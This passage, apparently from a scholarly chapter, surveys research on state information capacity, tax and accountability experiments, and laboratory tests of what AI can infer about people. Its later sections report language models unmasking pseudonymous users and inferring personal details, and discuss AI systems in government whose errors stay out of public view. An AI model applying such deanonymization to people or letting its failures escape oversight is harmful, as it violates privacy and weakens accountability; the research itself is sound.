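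Economic historians usually interpret the same spikes as a sign that people were bad with numbers. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari examined this in the Italian census of 1871 by comparing provinces, men with women, and married people with single ones. Heaping was worse where more people were illiterate, but ability alone could not easily explain some of the differences. A'Hearn and colleagues conclude that culture and the strength of the state also mattered. Lee and Zhang count schooling as one way a state reaches people, but schooling also raises incomes, which makes tax easier to collect, so their correlation does not show how much of the extra tax came from better information.

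A census can record an age for nearly everyone it counts and still get many of those ages wrong. Broadstreet's *Count me if you can*, a blog post on imperial Russia, gives the 1897 census an average Myers score of 15.1, about the same as Mexico's in 1960, though the census-takers left only 0.03 percent of ages unknown.

The score is of little use for comparing rich countries today. Once every newborn gets a birth certificate, hardly anyone has to guess their age, so a country will score close to 0 whether its government holds ten facts about each person or ten thousand. The agency that stopped Ana's payments, for example, knows her date of birth but is wrong about where her nephew lives, and the score would not reflect that error.

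### Whether information brings in tax

*The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020) measures information capacity, a state's ability to collect and process reliable information. Its index covers 85 states since 1789 and is based on when each state began to hold regular and reliable censuses, register births and deaths, keep a population register, publish statistical yearbooks and run a statistical agency. States tended to score higher after they extended the vote to more people, but not after elections became more competitive. Perhaps governments needed to know more about the people whose votes they now had to win, or perhaps the same reformers wanted both a wider vote and better information.

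vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer (2023), in *No taxation without informational foundation*, used Lee and Zhang's scores to study taxation from 1980 to 2010. States with better information collected more tax, even after they allowed for other likely causes. The tax could also have paid for the information, so they looked at how Chile and Argentina began to collect it in the nineteenth century. The first statistical offices had only a handful of staff. Much of the work fell to provincial governors, and the Catholic Church already had records of births and deaths. These offices were cheap enough that the state did not need a lot of tax revenue first. Once it had the data and trained clerks, it could use both to design and collect taxes.

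But landowners and merchants in both countries supported the censuses because the results helped them plan their investments. A government that the rich support may find it easier both to count people and to tax them, so the case studies are better evidence that information came before taxes than that it caused them.

Researchers can better identify causes when a state's information improves by accident. In *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), Garfias and Sellars studied a new way of refining silver in colonial Mexico. It needed mercury, which the Spanish Crown monopolized, so officials could estimate a district's silver output from the mercury it bought. The Crown then replaced local intermediaries with its own agents more often in mining districts than elsewhere, and later invested more in information there. Rulers had little reason to make such investments while local elites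 governed for them.

States also collect information deliberately, but this does not always help them. Degrave tested this on Napoleon's land survey in *The Limits of Informational Capacity* (2024; journal version, *The Limits of Information Capacity*, 2026), using records from 2,697 French cantons (groups of neighboring communes) between 1807 and 1845. Surveyors reached different places in different years, so she could compare changes in places they had mapped with changes in places they had not. As the survey advanced, the state collected less land tax. It did not use force less often to collect the tax, and its tax collectors did not become more professional.

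Degrave blames landowners' influence. The central government ran the survey until 1821, then left it to the departments, where landowners had more say in how surveyors recorded their land. She compared neighboring cantons surveyed before and after this change and found that, in 1881, the centrally surveyed ones paid more tax per person.

Revenue may be too narrow a test, because the survey's official purpose was to share the tax out fairly. In 1817 the average land tax rate was 16.6 percent in the Cantal and 10 percent in the neighboring Haute-Loire, and some individuals paid 2.4 percent while others paid 50 percent. A map could have reduced such gaps without raising revenue. Still, the study gives reason for caution about national averages. Lee and Zhang cite Sweden's 1628 survey as an example of a state learning to monitor its citizens, but according to Degrave, Sweden never used it directly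 to revise taxes. Countries also tend to reform several things at once, and a comparison of whole countries cannot separate the effects. France, for example, gained a civil code and regular censuses in the same decade as its survey.

States can also fail to use what they know about themselves. In *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, Phillips compared government records of the same schools and clinics across databases and years, and found that little changed when a school or clinic became more legible to the state.

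### Scoring governments

The best-known score for how readable governments are comes from *Measuring Transparency* (Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, 2014). It uses a statistical model to score 125 governments in each year from 1980 to 2010, based on which of 240 economic and social statistics collected by the World Bank they reported. The same researchers later found that mass protests were more common in autocracies that published more data. Their explanation is that people learned from the data that others also had reason to complain.

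The score gives a government credit for publishing a figure, whether or not it is accurate. Jacques Necker's misleading accounts of 1781 would have raised France's score. The score also measures little of officials' own conduct. Mexico could abolish its transparency institute and keep its score, as long as it went on publishing economic data.

The score also does not separate what a government knows from what it is willing to share. Suppose a poor country's government has figures for 100 of the 240 items and publishes 90, while a rich country's government has 200 and publishes 120. The rich country scores higher, although its government withholds 80 figures and the poor country's government withholds only 10.

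The overlap between the two measures makes it hard to tell whether states that read their people well are also more open. A government cannot publish an unemployment rate that nobody has measured, and Brambor and colleagues give states credit for publishing yearbooks. The two scores would therefore tend to rise together even if well-informed governments were no more willing to share. Wealth and democracy could also raise both. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether citizens demanded openness because the state knew so much about them, or the state learned more because people trusted it. The data also end in 2010, so they cannot show whether AI has changed the relationship.

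### Open budgets in the United States

Alt and Lowry avoided some of these problems by comparing American states, which share a currency, a constitution and a party system. They scored each state's budget process from 1972 to 2000 on nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether all spending is in one bill, whether nonpartisan staff write the bills, and whether agencies must publish performance measures. The average state scored about four out of nine. They then studied 263 elections in which the governor could run again, and counted a governor who chose not to run as defeated.

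Openness by itself did not help governors, but it changed how voters responded to taxes. The table uses Alt and Lowry's estimates to compare a governor under whom taxes rose by 15 percent over two years with one under whom they fell by 5 percent. Unlike the simple model, their full model allows taxes, openness and re-election to affect one another.

| Items met out of nine | Change in chance of re-election, full model | Change in chance of re-election, simple model |
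|---|---|---|
| 2 | −64 points | −26 points |
| 4 | −21 points | −8 points |
| 5 | 0 | +1 point |
| 7 | +42 points | +20 points |

In both models, voters appear to have punished tax increases where the budget was hard to follow, but not once a state met about five items. The size of these effects is much less certain. Few states scored very high, and at the bottom of the scale the full model predicts a fall of more than 100 points, which is impossible. The basic pattern held when Alt and Lowry left out the Southern and border states or the governors who chose not to run.

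Taxes also grew faster in states with open budgets, as Ferejohn's model predicts if voters trust open politicians with more money. In the full statistical model, each extra item went with about 7 percentage points more tax growth over two years, but in a simpler one it went with only about half a point. The result also weakened when Alt and Lowry left out some unusual cases. They found it mainly under Republican governors, whose voters may need more convincing that a tax increase is necessary.

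Alt and Lowry do not claim to have tested Ferejohn's model, because they could not observe whether voters chose to monitor governors. States rarely change their budget rules, and states with close elections and polarized parties tend to be more open.

### Oil and democracy

Rentier theory predicts that a government with oil income will answer less to its citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. He also found some support for the theory's explanation that low taxes and generous spending reduce citizens' demand for a say in government. But oil-rich governments also spent more on their armed forces, which could explain part of the result.

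Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic to begin with. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and compared them with oil-poor countries in the same region. Countries did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew, and some became more democratic.

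In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments nationalized their oil industries. They reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data with this in mind and found that oil had made it harder for countries to become democratic since about 1980.

This reply is persuasive, since rentier theory concerns money that reaches the government. It also fits Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil. Menaldo has since argued in *The Institutions Curse* (2016) that causation may run the other way, with governments too weak to tax turning to oil.

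Media freedom is a more direct measure than democracy of whether people can find out what their government does. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), by Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, finds that media were less free in autocracies with more oil, including when they compared the same country at different times. They reason that a dictator needs a fairly free press to learn which of his officials are doing a bad job, but that one with plenty of oil can tolerate bad officials.

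### Fewer AI failures, or hidden ones

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) is one of the few papers to bring AI into such statistics. It starts with imperial China, where emperors had the right to decide but could not read every report. In 207 BC the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer at court and called it a horse. He later had the officials who called it a deer prosecuted, and after that everyone feared him. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who carried urgent military reports gradually came to decide which ones the emperor saw first.

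Niu thinks AI could gain a similar position in government offices. If software finds the relevant files, ranks them and drafts a decision, an official may sign because checking would take too long. Errors then never become a public issue, because the agency handles complaints one at a time. Legislatures can miss these errors because they mostly wait for citizens or journalists to complain instead of inspecting agencies themselves.

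To look for signs of this, Niu followed ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 and compared each country with itself over time. The United Nations scores each government's online services from 0 to 1, and the AI Incident Database collects publicly reported AI failures. A rise of 0.1 in a country's online services score went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database would record any failure there the following year.

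Better systems could explain this, but so could unreported failures. Suppose a country has 20 AI failures a year and each has a 5 percent chance of reaching the database. The chance that at least one does is 64 percent. That chance falls to 40 percent if the government prevents half the failures, but also if it prevents none and halves each failure's chance of becoming public. Niu accepts that the data cannot distinguish these cases.

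Niu leans toward the explanation that failures are hidden, partly because online services were not linked to the number of incidents per million people. Niu argues that if digital government made AI safer, countries that had incidents should have had fewer of them. Niu describes this test as covering only cases where an incident was recorded, but it uses the same 80 observations as the main test, so it seems to include years with no incidents. It is therefore weak evidence against the safety explanation.

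Niu also cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Both governments were highly digitized, and in both countries the harm built up for years before it became a major public issue. These cases show that a lack of public scandal can hide serious failures, but not that it usually does, because nobody can make a similar list of the scandals that good administration prevented.

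The correlation may also be due to chance, since the main estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A second method gives a significant estimate, but it uses only six countries because it has to drop those that had an incident in every year or in none. The database also includes failures by private companies, such as self-driving car crashes, and it is hard to see why better online public services would keep those out of the news.

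An auditor could tell the two explanations apart by checking a random sample of each agency's AI-assisted decisions, including ones nobody had complained about. If highly digitized agencies made fewer mistakes in the sample, their lower number of publicly known mistakes would reflect better decisions. If they made as many mistakes as other agencies but fewer became public, Niu's suspicion would be right. The auditor would need access to the agencies' files, which a researcher working from public databases does not have.

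## Field experiments on taxation, public information and accountability

Countries that tax heavily differ from oil states in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of taxation statistically. In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets a tax bill or a piece of information, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. Researchers have used such experiments to test whether people demand more from a government that taxes them, as the fiscal contract argument assumes, and whether information about officials changes what officials do or how people vote.

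### Taxing a city for the first time

When the Democratic Republic of Congo divided up its provinces in 2015, the province governed from Kananga lost a diamond district and, according to its finance minister, 40 percent of its revenue. The governor turned to a property tax that almost nobody had ever paid. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) studies the campaign that followed, in which a lottery decided which neighborhoods the tax collectors visited in 2016 and which had to wait.

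The collectors wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked the owner for the year's tax. Most owners owed about two dollars, a typical household's daily income. In the neighborhoods the collectors visited, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent in the others. Early the next year the provincial government held town hall meetings about taxes and spending. Weigel's team invited 2,913 property owners to a meeting, until violence in the city ended the meetings, and gave them a form for evaluating the government that they could drop in a locked box downtown. In neighborhoods the collectors had not visited, 16 percent of people attended a meeting or submitted a form. The share was 5 percentage points higher in the neighborhoods they had visited, though taking part cost people about a day's household income in fares and time.

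Most of the residents who spoke at the meetings wanted better services or more of a say in return for paying. One complained that erosion was threatening the neighborhoods while the government did nothing, and asked why people should pay. Within the taxed neighborhoods, people whom the collectors had registered were more likely to take part than people they hadn't, but people who had paid were no more likely to take part than people who hadn't. Weigel thinks bargaining explains this best, since someone who has not yet paid still has something to withhold, though it does not explain why some who had already paid also came.

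Taxed residents also thought that the government knew more about taxpayers and lost less money to theft, but not that it did more to inform people about its policies. Weigel measured residents' demands, not whether the government met them. ICTD, a research center on taxation, adds that the experiment captures the shock of a first tax, which may wear off, and that 75 percent of the people at the meetings were men.

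### Whether the money has to come from taxes

The political scientist Lucy Martin used a game to separate the effect of taxation from that of everything that comes with it. Innovations in Poverty Action's *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda* reports a sample of 371 Kampala residents in 2012 and 2013. One player, the "Leader," divided a fund between himself and a "Citizen," who could then pay to punish him. Sometimes the fund was a windfall, and sometimes it came from a tax on the Citizen's own money. *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin 2016) reports that taxed Citizens were 12 or 13 percent more willing to punish, and that the increase was 30 percent among those with the most experience of paying taxes. Citizens played only once with each Leader, so they could not have been punishing him to get better treatment from him in a later round.

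Martin explains this by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Suppose a leader controls a fund of 4 that he ought to give to a citizen. She feels losses twice as strongly as gains, and punishing him is as bad for her as missing a gain of 2. If the fund was a gift, she punishes him for keeping more than 2 of it. If it came from her taxes, she punishes him for keeping more than 1.

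Outside the game, she contrasts two events in Uganda in 2012. Almost $20 million of foreign aid vanished from accounts in the prime minister's office, and few people protested. In the town of Lira, market vendors who paid fees to the city dumped garbage in front of City Hall because the city had stopped collecting it. The vendors may have acted because they paid fees, but rotting garbage is also much easier to notice than missing aid.

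*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) studied the question with a real government. Shortly before an election for district head, canvassers visited 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district funded largely by oil and gas money and transfers from the capital. Some people paid a simulated tax and heard what share of the district budget came from taxes, while others heard what share came from outside money. In the taxed group, 81 percent wanted to learn more about how the district spent its budget, compared with 76 percent of the others. The taxed group was also more likely to withdraw support from the incumbent, but was no more willing to take part in politics.

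Half of each group also learned how the government was spending its money. This raised interest in the budget by 7 or 8 percentage points, whether or not people had paid the tax. Windfalls apparently made people less curious about waste but no more tolerant of it once they knew. According to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications, other researchers reran Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked. This confirms most of the calculations but doesn't show that the result would recur elsewhere.

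Brandon de la Cuesta, Lucy Martin and colleagues complicated the argument further with games in Uganda and Ghana and a nationwide survey experiment in Uganda. People put more pressure on leaders when they felt that public money was theirs. Simple interventions could make them feel this way about oil and aid money, and their demands were then indistinguishable from those of taxpayers. If so, people can care where a government's money goes without being taxed, as long as someone persuades them that it is theirs. Persuading them may be harder in some places. In Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, researchers found it easier to strengthen people's sense of owning taxes than their sense of owning the fees.

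De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues also found that people were less willing to punish leaders over a tax they could hardly see, and that Ugandans barely noticed long-established taxes on purchases. This is a problem for the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose. Customers would pay it as part of the price of an AI service, so it could fund a government without making them feel like taxpayers.

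### Whether openness brings in more tax

In the fiscal contract argument, a ruler opens his books because people will then pay more tax. The evidence that openness raises payment is weaker than the evidence that taxed people make demands. In the Argentine town of Junín, Lucio Castro and Carlos Scartascini (2015) added messages to the property tax bills of randomly chosen owners. A reminder about fines and legal action raised payment by about 5 percentage points, but telling people what the town had done with the money had no effect on average.

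In Sierra Leone, researchers let people discuss the local budget in town hall meetings held over mobile phones. The International Growth Centre's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?* reports that the meetings could raise the government's legitimacy, but only supporters of the incumbent paid more tax.

### Auditors, villagers and gravel

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) compares two ways of checking on officials in some 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Olken arranged for some villages to learn in advance that state auditors would definitely inspect the project, when the usual chance was 4 percent. In other villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the spending, and in some of these it also gave people anonymous comment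 forms.

To find out how much money had gone missing, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated what the materials should have cost. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. In villages that expected an audit, the share of spending that nobody could account for was about 8 percentage points lower than in other villages, where it was more than a quarter. The invitations brought more people to the meetings but had little effect on the total amount missing. Officials stole less from wages, but not from materials. Workers know whether they were paid and have reason to complain if they weren't, but they can't see how much gravel is under the road, and no one worker bears the loss when some is missing.

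Officials could still benefit from the project in other ways. In the villages that expected an audit, more relatives of the project's officials got jobs on it, perhaps because auditors check receipts and there are valid ones for wages paid to a relative who turns up for work.

### Asking for your own file

Leonid Peisakhin and Paul Pinto (2010) tested whether India's Right to Information Act helped poor people get ration cards, which entitle them to subsidized food. They randomly assigned a small number of Delhi slum residents to four groups. The first only applied for a card. The second also submitted a letter of support from a local organization, the third also paid a bribe, and the fourth also filed a request under the act asking what had happened to their application. The group that filed requests did almost as well as the group that paid bribes, and the other two did much worse.

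The request worked although nothing was published and the applicant may not have cared about the answer. The act lets an information commissioner fine the responsible official personally for each day he is late, which gave the clerk a reason to deal with the application before he had to explain the delay. The support letter gave him no such reason. The experiment was small and took place in one city, and its applicants were already entitled to a card and only needed an office to process their papers.

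### Telling voters

In Ferejohn's model, voters who learn what an official could have done always act on it. *Policing Politicians* (Humphreys and Weinstein 2012), a preliminary analysis, tested this in Uganda. The researchers worked with a local organization that published a yearly scorecard for every member of parliament (MP), covering attendance, speeches, committee work and service to constituents. MPs had attended 23 of 87 sittings on average, and three had attended none. A lottery chose the MPs whose constituents would also discuss the results at local workshops before the 2011 election, and the organization told those MPs in December 2007.

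The MPs who faced a workshop did no better on any part of the scorecard than other MPs. The workshops also did not make good MPs more likely to win or bad ones more likely to lose. Shortly before the election, the organization handed out nearly 60,000 flyers with the latest scores. People in the areas that received them were no more likely to have heard of the scorecard than people elsewhere.

In 2008, an interviewer took voters through their MP's scorecard. Those who learned that the MP was better than they had thought became more supportive, and those who learned that the MP was worse became less supportive. But seeing the scorecard made no difference to how the same people said they had voted in 2011. They may have forgotten it, or they may have told the interviewer in 2008 what she seemed to want to hear.

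Humphreys and Weinstein blame the politicians for part of the failure. Some told local officials not to cooperate, or sent the police to stop a workshop. Others attended workshops and explained the grades themselves. On some measures, people in constituencies with workshops had a less accurate idea of their MP's scores than people elsewhere. Most MPs also had little to fear, since the median winning margin was 19 percentage points. Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch (2018) later found that scorecard information improved the performance of Ugandan district councillors where elections were competitive.

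A single trial might find no effect just by chance, so Thad Dunning, Guy Grossman and colleagues (2019) coordinated seven trials in six countries, including Benin, Brazil, Mexico and Uganda, in a project called Metaketa. Each team gave voters information about incumbents before an election, and the teams agreed on how to combine their results before they saw any data. This matters because researchers are otherwise more likely to publish trials that find an effect. The combined results showed no overall effect on whether or how people voted.

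Individual Metaketa trials suggest why. In Brazil, Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo found that voters condemned a hypothetical mayor with irregular accounts in a survey, but did not punish their own mayor for the same thing. In Uganda, Mark Buntaine and colleagues sent people text messages about irregularities in local budgets. The messages affected votes for councillors, but not for the more prominent district chairs, about whom people had probably already made up their minds.

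Real audits have sometimes done better. Brazil's federal government chose towns by lottery, audited their spending and published the findings. Humphreys and Weinstein cite Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan's estimate that each documented corruption violation cut a mayor's chance of re-election by 20 percent. In a 2018 paper with Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan found that corruption was about 8 percent lower in towns that had been audited before. They attribute most of this reduction to fear of legal trouble rather than fear of losing votes.

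### Patients and clinics

The most encouraging result on citizens monitoring public services came from Uganda. In *Power to the People* (2009), Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson studied 50 rural clinics and the communities they served. In half the communities, chosen at random, villagers received a report card on their clinic, discussed it among themselves, and then met the staff to agree on a plan for improvements, though they had no power to fire or fine anyone. After a year, these communities had 20 percent more outpatients than the others, and the death rate of children under five was 33 percent lower.

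Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson tested the same idea with 376 clinics. They found slightly better treatment and more satisfied patients, but no increase in clinic visits and no fall in child deaths. They also did not find that people put more pressure on staff, so the improvements may have come from nurses and doctors who already wanted to do better.

A fall of a third in child mortality was always surprising for an intervention of a few meetings, and with only 25 clinics on each side, a few unusual places could have affected the average a lot, so the larger trial deserves more weight. Clinics may also have improved between the two trials, leaving villagers less to complain about. The report card still seems to have mattered in the original project. Björkman, Svensson and Damien de Walque reported in 2017 that holding the meetings without providing information about the clinic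 had little effect.

### Who reads, and what they can do about it

The experiments fit fairly well with the rule that information about an official changes his behavior if it reaches someone who can punish him, but does little if it is only published. The road builders feared the auditors and the Delhi clerk feared a fine, but the villagers at the accountability meetings could only complain.

Voters have more power over an MP than anyone else, yet most of them did nothing with what they learned. A single vote rarely decides an election, so a voter who cares about attendance in parliament gains nothing by acting on it unless thousands of others do the same. She also has to weigh attendance against the MP's party, his ethnic group and the road he promised. The Delhi applicant wanted only one thing and didn't need anyone else to join in. Even people with power therefore need it to be worth their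 while, as individuals, to use it over a particular piece of information. The Brazilian voters who punished corrupt mayors are an exception, though they had unusually clear evidence from auditors with no stake in the election.

The 2009 clinic result seemed a more serious exception because villagers with no formal power appeared to save lives, but the larger trial makes it a weak one.

Olken's experiment and the Delhi experiment best support the rule, because each compared different kinds of pressure on the same officials. The rest of the evidence compares trials in different countries, so other differences between the countries could explain the results, a problem field experiments are meant to avoid. Auditors have more power to punish than a village meeting does, but they also know how to read an account book, which most villagers do not. Olken's results don't show how much of the difference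 in their effects came from expertise.

### From gravel to scores

Almost all of these trials took place in countries where many people had never paid a direct tax or seen a report on their representative. In Britain, the government sends taxpayers a yearly summary of how it spends their money. Lucy Barnes and colleagues (2018) encouraged a random group of people to look at theirs, and found that the summary taught them something about public spending but did not change their attitudes. They were already taxpayers, so the summary could not shock them as the tax collector had shocked the residents of Kananga. But rich states usually have auditors, courts and ombudsmen who can act on what they read, and the trials give more reason to hope that these institutions will do so than that ordinary voters will.

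None of the trials involved AI, and an AI-run system may lack the features that made some of them work. The tax collectors in Kananga had to knock on doors, and residents could see from the number on the wall that the government now knew about them. A government that built its register from satellite images and phone records could learn as much without anyone noticing, and people who do not know they are on a list have no reason to ask for anything in return.

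Olken could find out what the officials had stolen because he could measure the gravel still in the road. An auditor of the agency that stopped Ana's payments can examine the model, but he can't tell whether it is wrong without knowing who sleeps in her flat. He would have to send people to visit a sample of claimants, which costs far more than reading a log.

Ana could also file a request like the one in Delhi, where a fine for lateness gave a clerk a reason to process an overdue application. Ana's agency has already processed her application, in a fraction of a second, and can answer her request on time with a score of 0.81. A fine would help her only if the law also punished answers that don't let her see the mistake.

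An agency that scores claims could cheaply test whether telling people why they were refused exposes errors. It already sends thousands of letters, so it could randomly choose which refused claimants are also told the facts that counted most against them, such as an address that did not match. If more of those claimants then appealed and won, the agency would know that errors had gone uncorrected under its usual letter. It could run the same kind of test on its own staff by telling randomly chosen offices in advance that an outside auditor would recheck every refusal. An agency that had been recording savings from wrongly stopped payments would be reluctant to run either experiment, so a legislature or a court would probably have to order it.

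## Laboratory tests of what AI can infer about people and of attempts to hide

A language model with access to Ana's text messages could probably infer what her benefit form had no place to record about her nephew. Researchers can measure this ability in a laboratory by testing a model on people whose details they already know and counting its mistakes. They can also test whether people can hide from the model.

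### Reading without a form

A government that takes a census chooses its categories first and then fits every household into them. The developers of a machine-learning model instead train it on many past cases, and it finds the combinations of details that tended to go with the outcome they want to predict.

*Artificial intelligence and the state* (Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues, 2025) compares statistics with neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. Statistics needs a table with a row for each person and a column for each variable, usually filled in from people's answers to questions. A neural network can also use photographs, free text and the constant stream of data from phones and sensors, which people often don't know they are producing. An ordinary computer program follows rules that someone wrote, such as "if income is below this amount, pay." A neural network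 stores what it has learned as millions or billions of numerical weights, so if a claimant asks why it refused her, there may be no explanation beyond those weights. Amazon once trained a system on past job applications to pick promising candidates. The company had removed the applicants' gender, but the system detected it from other cues and rejected women.

Fourcade and Gordon (2020), in *Learning Like a State*, argue that a government with such tools no longer has to simplify society to make it legible, because categories emerge from the data. The legal scholar Fleur Johns argues that legibility is no longer even a precondition for action. Governments and aid agencies once drew up plans from maps and censuses, but they increasingly release a rough trial version of a policy and learn from the response.

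People can argue about a census category because it has a name, as the Indian caste associations did when they petitioned for a higher place. Törnberg and colleagues point out that a model may sort people into clusters that match no existing idea of a group, so nobody can campaign to change them. Fourcade and Gordon note that people used to trust an expert's decision partly because they could question her reasoning afterward. They also note that some caseworkers now doubt their own judgment when it differs from the computer's result.

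These arguments concern where the technology leads, and they fit neural networks better than the simpler scoring models many agencies use, which may give each of forty items its own visible weight. Standard categories are also still in use. Researchers who test what a model can infer usually ask it for a person's age, sex or income, much as a census-taker would. But because software supplies the answers, the person described never sees a wrong entry and can't correct it.

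### Guessing facts from posts and pictures

The best-known early test is *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Robin Staab and colleagues. They gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each user, such as occupation, income and place of residence. The first guess of the best model, GPT-4, was correct about 85 percent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. A guess counted as correct if it agreed with people who had read the same comments and could use a search engine, but nobody checked the answers with the users. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, cites a 2025 system by Yuntao Du and colleagues that extracted such facts with 85 to 92 percent accuracy.

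In 2024 Batuhan Tömekçe and colleagues found that AI models could also infer facts about the owners of photographs with up to 78 percent accuracy, using clues from the surroundings rather than anyone's appearance. PIGEON, a system that Lukas Haas and colleagues built in 2023, guesses where a street-level photograph was taken. Worldwide, more than 40 percent of its guesses were within 25 kilometers of the correct location, and it beat one of the best human players of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr all six times they played.

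If an agency needs eight facts about each person, and a model gets each fact right 90 percent of the time with independent errors, only 43 percent of people will have a fully correct record. The model may also make more errors about some groups than others. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* gives the example of a thumbs-up, which signals approval in Western countries and contempt in parts of the Middle East and Africa. A model that learned mostly from one group's posts could misread another's.

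### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can identify a person. Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to identify 87 percent of Americans. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four places and times distinguished 95 percent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named reviewers on a film website. These methods all needed data in tables. Someone who wrote on a forum under a pseudonym was fairly safe, because an investigator would have had to read everything she wrote, and few people were worth that much work.

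Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models remove that protection. To avoid unmasking anyone who was really hiding, they mostly used people whose identity or second profile they already knew. One test covered 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67 percent), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

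They also compared language models with an updated version of the Netflix method in larger pools of accounts. The table gives the share of people each method identified when it was set strictly enough for 99 of every 100 answers to be right.

| What the researchers matched | Accounts in the pool | Netflix method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn pages with Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
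| One person's posts in general and specialized film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| One person's Reddit comments from before and after a gap of a year | 10,000 | close to 0% | about a third |

The film test was hard because the models saw only which films people had discussed and what they thought of them, and almost half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. People who wrote about more films were easier to identify. When the researchers accepted one wrong answer in ten, the models identified 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

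Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were probably easier to identify than someone who wants to stay hidden. A user who links to her LinkedIn page may not guard her privacy elsewhere, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps separate. Their most realistic test used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some details. Their agent named 11 of the 33 scientists they tried, and they judged nine of the names correct, though they could not fully verify this. Another group found that language models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions, so careful editing may still protect some people.

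They argue that the false alarm rate should be about the same in real use, since a careful searcher has no reason to make more wrong guesses about ordinary users. Even if that is true, the share of answers that are wrong depends on how many of the people searched for have an account in the pool. Suppose a police force runs 10,000 names through a tool that finds 45 percent of the people who have an account in the pool and wrongly matches 0.5 percent of all names to somebody else's account.

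| Names out of 10,000 with an account in the pool | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 45 | 50 | 47% |

The tool is the same in each row, but in the last one most of the people it identifies did not write the posts. The police could set a higher confidence threshold for reporting a match, but they would then find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find, their method could find 9 percent of those people, with nine in ten of its matches correct. This estimate is much less certain than their others because it requires a rate of only about one false alarm in a million searches, and they tested the method on about 5,000 people who had no match. Even with no false alarms in 5,000 searches, the true rate could still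 be 6 in 10,000. At that rate, more than 98 percent of matches would be wrong.

The tests are more convincing about how much time AI saves. Reading a stranger's posts closely used to take hours, so officials and stalkers did it only when they were already interested in the person. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block such searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarizing or searching.

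### Noise and cloaks

In earlier centuries people hid by moving away or making false declarations. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Obfuscation* (2015), describe a digital tactic similar to the false declaration, in which people add ambiguous or misleading information so that an observer cannot tell which part is true. In one of their examples, Second World War aircraft dropped strips of foil that filled enemy radar screens with false echoes. Nissenbaum also helped create TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides a person's web searches among automatic ones on other subjects.

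Brunton and Nissenbaum recommend obfuscation mainly to people who can neither refuse to be observed nor find out what happens to their data, and they don't claim that it always works. Sometimes it only delays discovery. That was enough for wartime planes that dropped foil to confuse radar, but search histories are kept for longer. In 2010 Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena showed that a search engine with a short record of someone's earlier searches could use standard machine-learning tools to break the protection of TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides real searches among decoys.

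Fawkes, a program released in 2020 by Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, applies a similar idea to faces. Before someone posts a photograph of herself, Fawkes changes it in ways people hardly notice. A face-recognition system trained on such photographs learns a distorted version of her face and then fails to recognize her in an ordinary picture. In the original tests, Fawkes protected people more than 95 percent of the time, and it worked every time against commercial services from Microsoft and Amazon.

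*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), by Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, showed that a company could defeat Fawkes by waiting for better models, or by using the program itself to train a system that ignored the changes. By then people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times. A stronger version would not protect photographs that companies had already copied. When someone posts an altered photograph, the alteration has to work against every model that anyone later trains on it, whereas a Malaysian farmer who underreported his harvest had to fool the tithe collector only once. Someone who wrote under a pseudonym ten years ago, trusting that nobody would ever read it all, has the same problem as the person who posts the photograph.

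### Faking a published score

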